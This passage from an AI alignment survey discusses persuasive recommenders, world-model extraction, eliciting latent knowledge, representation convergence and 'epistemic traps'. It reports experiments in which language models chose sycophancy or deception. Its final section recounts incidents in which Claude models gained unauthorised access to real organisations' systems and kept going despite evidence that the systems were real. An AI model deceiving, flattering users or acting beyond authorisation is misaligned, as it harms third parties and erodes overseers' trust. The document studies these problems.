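| Surveys per user | Apparent direct effect of persuasion, carelessness only | Apparent direct effect, with Var(C) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| 100 | −0.96 | +0.35 |
| No limit | −1.0 | +0.33 |

Four surveys are enough to stop the agent from persuading users if carelessness is the only source of error, but no number is enough if there is a lasting gap, because the average then approaches M + C instead of M. The record accurately measures something other than the opinion, so it has the wrong referent. As with two signals from one network, agreement between the surveys doesn't reveal the gap.

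Surveying more users, rather than surveying the same users more often, fixes neither problem. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, which is why the intervals in Cao's simulation contained the true value less often as the samples grew.

### Capable agents must have learned how the world works

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the best argument for optimism. It proves that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have one.

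The environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probability P of moving from one state to another under a given action never changes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of steps. The only assumption about the agent is competence, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

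An observer can extract the agent's model from its choices alone, by setting goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a political post turns an indifferent user into an enthusiast. The agent must commit to either more than k conversions in 100 attempts or at most k. A competent agent chooses "more" when k is small and "at most" when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, the probability of conversion is about 30%.

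The error in a probability recovered this way is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.11 at a depth of n = 50 and 0.02 at n = 1,000. Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one has an error of at most 0.03 at n = 1,000. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell in proportion to 1/√n.

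This matters for path-specific objectives because the most principled way to forecast M(ā) requires simulating the whole system. Richens and colleagues list Farquhar and colleagues' work among the safety proposals that require an accurate predictive model, and suggest that designers could extract such a model from a capable agent. The extracted model would be more accurate as the agent became better at long tasks.

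### What accurate prediction leaves open

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but a recommender never observes its users' opinions. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally capable.

The observer also has to describe the goals in terms of particular states. If those states include the accounts a user follows but not the user's opinion, the method recovers an accurate model of the follow list. The result does not show which variable people care about.

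Even a perfect model of this kind may leave out the causal arrows that a path-specific objective needs. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X causes Y within the same time step. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal if it knows how likely each combination of X and Y is after each action, but these probabilities almost always fit an arrow from Y to X as well as one from X to Y. If X is opinion and Y is engagement, the agent can plan perfectly without knowing whether opinions drive engagement. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, under which an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to varied environments can therefore give an agent causal knowledge that pursuing varied goals does not.

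The guarantee also does not cover a recommender trained only to get the next click, because a second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any model. When an event is rare, the error bound can exceed the event's probability. At P = 0.001, with a depth of 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0015. A competent agent's model may therefore be inaccurate about the rare, very influential feeds that can do the most damage.

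### What is true and what a person would believe

An agent may know a user's opinion and still not report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake that looks real on camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. The designers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations, but they can only train it on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer.

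Two kinds of reporter fit this training data. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms and reports what people should believe. The "human simulator" predicts what people would believe after watching the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them, because they give identical answers throughout the training set. If people make even one labelling mistake, training favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

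Suppose a designer trains a reporter to state users' opinions, using survey answers as the labels. If the persuasive feed makes users understate how far their opinions have moved, more data and capability make the reporter better at predicting the survey answers, including that error.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems using causal influence diagrams. The paper calls an agent honest if it reports what it believes most likely, and robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in its environment. The first result supports the optimists. In suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer believes only true answers, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

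The other two results concern whether training produces an honest agent:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent reports what the evaluator would believe.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent.

The first of these makes capability part of the problem, since a less capable agent might not learn the pattern. The second applies only to training methods that do not favour any robustly capable agent over another, and it shows that their success is not certain, though still possible. A method that also examined the agent's internal workings might favour the honest agent. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator and found a possible failure for each, but in 2021 they still thought many promising approaches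 remained.

### Variables that exist only in human models

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its designers think in terms of the same variables. John Wentworth questions this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People infer most of what they value, such as the happiness of others, rather than observe it. These things are variables in people's own models of the world, and they need not correspond to anything in an AI's model or in the world. For example, someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, and an AI could not learn what to do for that person from any amount of data about ghosts.

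Wentworth says the problem is the kind of data the AI has as well as the amount. In one of his examples, an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world lower when its pictures include mass graves, and the AI concludes that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. More rankings of the same kind would strengthen that conclusion, because they record people's estimates of how good each world is rather than how good it actually is, which is what people care about.

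A user's opinion may not be a single variable. The user might express one view in a survey, argue for another among friends and vote according to a third. An excellent model could predict all three without containing any one quantity that could properly be called the user's opinion. The designer would then have to decide which of the three to protect, and better prediction would not settle that choice.

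Wentworth does not think all human concepts are like this. Trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. If opinions are more like trees than like ghosts, a capable agent might arrive at the same variable as its designers without their help.

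### Whether different learners find the same variables

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one agent to be sure it can translate a hidden variable into another agent's terms. Roughly, the variable must explain all the dependence between different parts of the data, and it must be recoverable from the data even when some parts are missing.

A user's opinion could come close to meeting the conditions if the user left hundreds of comments, since any large sample of the comments would reveal the opinion. More data about each user would help in this case. But if mood also affects all the comments, opinion alone doesn't explain how they depend on one another, and the variable that meets the conditions would contain both opinion and mood. The agents must still work out which words refer to which variables, as *Natural Latents* acknowledges.

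The best-known empirical version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which states that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to.

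Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained models to predict the results of actions, as an agent's world model must. They used five simulated environments, gave each model a different fixed vision system, and measured how far two models agreed about which situations were most alike. Models whose vision systems used the transformer architecture generally grew more similar to a reference model during training. In several cases, the researchers could also join layers from two models with a small adapter and lose little planning performance. A model with an older type of vision system, a convolutional network, stayed different throughout training. Similarity was also partly independent of how well a model planned, which counts against the idea that capability alone drives convergence.

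Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. They correct for this by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer match and checking how high the score gets by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure between networks largely disappeared. Items still tended to have the same nearest neighbours in different networks, but the distances between them did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the two kinds of score differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the correction can remove the trend when researchers report only the best-matching layers, so overall convergence remains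 an open question.

Models may also be similar for reasons other than a shared grasp of the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864 on a common scale, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so much of the similarity comes from architecture. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped true synonyms that looked different. This suggests that most of the models had learned more about which words occur together than about what the words mean.

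Even complete convergence between networks' representations would not ensure that a path-specific objective protects the right variable. Suppose one network represents each user by opinion and loyalty, (M, L), and another by their sum and difference, (M + L, M − L). Every distance between users in the second network is √2 times the distance in the first, so the relative similarities between users are identical. But protecting M + L, as in the earlier example of mixed variables, leads the agent to persuade users, whereas protecting M does not. The designer still has to separate and label the variables, which is the task of causal representation learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical point that convergence alone does not establish what a representation is about.

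### Errors that confirm themselves

So far, the data have not depended on the agent's beliefs. But an agent's beliefs affect its actions, which affect what it observes. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory from economics to show how an agent can keep a wrong model even with unlimited data of this kind.

The agent can only consider a limited set of models, and all of them may be wrong. It adopts whichever fits its observations best and then takes the action that is best according to that model. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if taking it produces data that lead the agent to take it again. Berk-Nash rationalizability is a looser condition that also covers actions the agent keeps returning to in a cycle. It requires only that the action belong to a set in which each action is the best choice under some belief that fits data produced by actions in the set.

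The main example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeable answers and 90% of honest corrections. An agent with a correct model would learn to be honest. The agent in the example instead assumes that the two approval rates add up to 100%, as if agreement and honesty were opposite ends of one scale. If it starts by always agreeing, it sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would earn 40%, and keeps agreeing. Further data only make it more certain of the 60%. If it starts by always being honest, it sees 90% approval and stays honest.

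More varied data would make this agent switch to honesty. If something forced it to be honest in more than 20% of its answers, the best-fitting model would favour honesty. Under this faulty assumption, honesty is the only rationalizable action when users approve of more than half of the honest answers and fewer than half of the agreeable ones. If they approve of fewer than half of both, the agent keeps switching, because whichever it has just tried looks worse than the other.

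A recommender might make a similar error if its model treats users' opinions as fixed. When it shows a persuasive feed, users become more attached to the promoted views. The model counts this attachment as a taste they always had, which gives the recommender a reason to keep showing the feed. Randomly assigning users to the persuasive feed or a different one would expose this mistake, because opinions would differ between the two groups. It would not expose the mistake of using the list of accounts a user follows as a proxy for their opinions.

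Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, in more than 30,000 trials with over 1.5 million interactions. In the sycophancy experiment, they varied the approval rates for honest and sycophantic answers over a 10 × 10 grid and ran 50 rounds at each point, with 10 random seeds. The models almost always chose honesty where the theory predicts it. Results varied widely where both answers usually earned approval, and the models switched between answers most often where neither did.

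A second experiment offered a choice between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it failed. Deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Instructions at the start gave each model a range of beliefs about that chance.

| Belief given to the model | Deception predicted by the theory | Deception observed |
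|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | Always | Close to 100%, even when detection was nearly certain |
| 10% to 60% | Possible at any level of risk | Intermediate, falling as the true risk rose |
| At least 90% | Never | Close to 0%, even when the true risk was zero |

In the first row, the agent can't believe in a risk above 10%, so it expects at least 80 points from deception, however often the deception fails.

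These experiments are less informative about learning than the theory is. The models' weights never changed, and each model saw only its ten most recent results, so the trials could not test whether a long record would correct a false belief. In the second experiment, the false belief came from the instructions, and the models may simply have followed them. Both games had only two actions and artificial payoffs. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs more than on its rewards, but in their first experiment they changed only the rewards, and the models' behaviour changed too.

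### A real case of discounted evidence

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The incidents show that an agent can receive plenty of evidence about its situation and still act on a false account of it. No path-based guarantee was in force, so the incidents are not a test of how one would have performed.

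The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model each piece of evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The evidence was therefore informative enough, but the model misinterpreted it during the task. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the task.

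This looks like a belief that explains away all contrary evidence, as in *Epistemic Traps*, but the belief may not have been sincere. In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation because it relied too much on what the models said they believed. Clearer evidence that a system was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less confident than it claimed.

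Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, closer to picking the wrong referent. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Better evidence that the company existed would not have helped. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

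In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment training reduced it in a separate test. Greater capability is probably not the main reason for the improvement, since the internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 and showed more concern about real-world harm.
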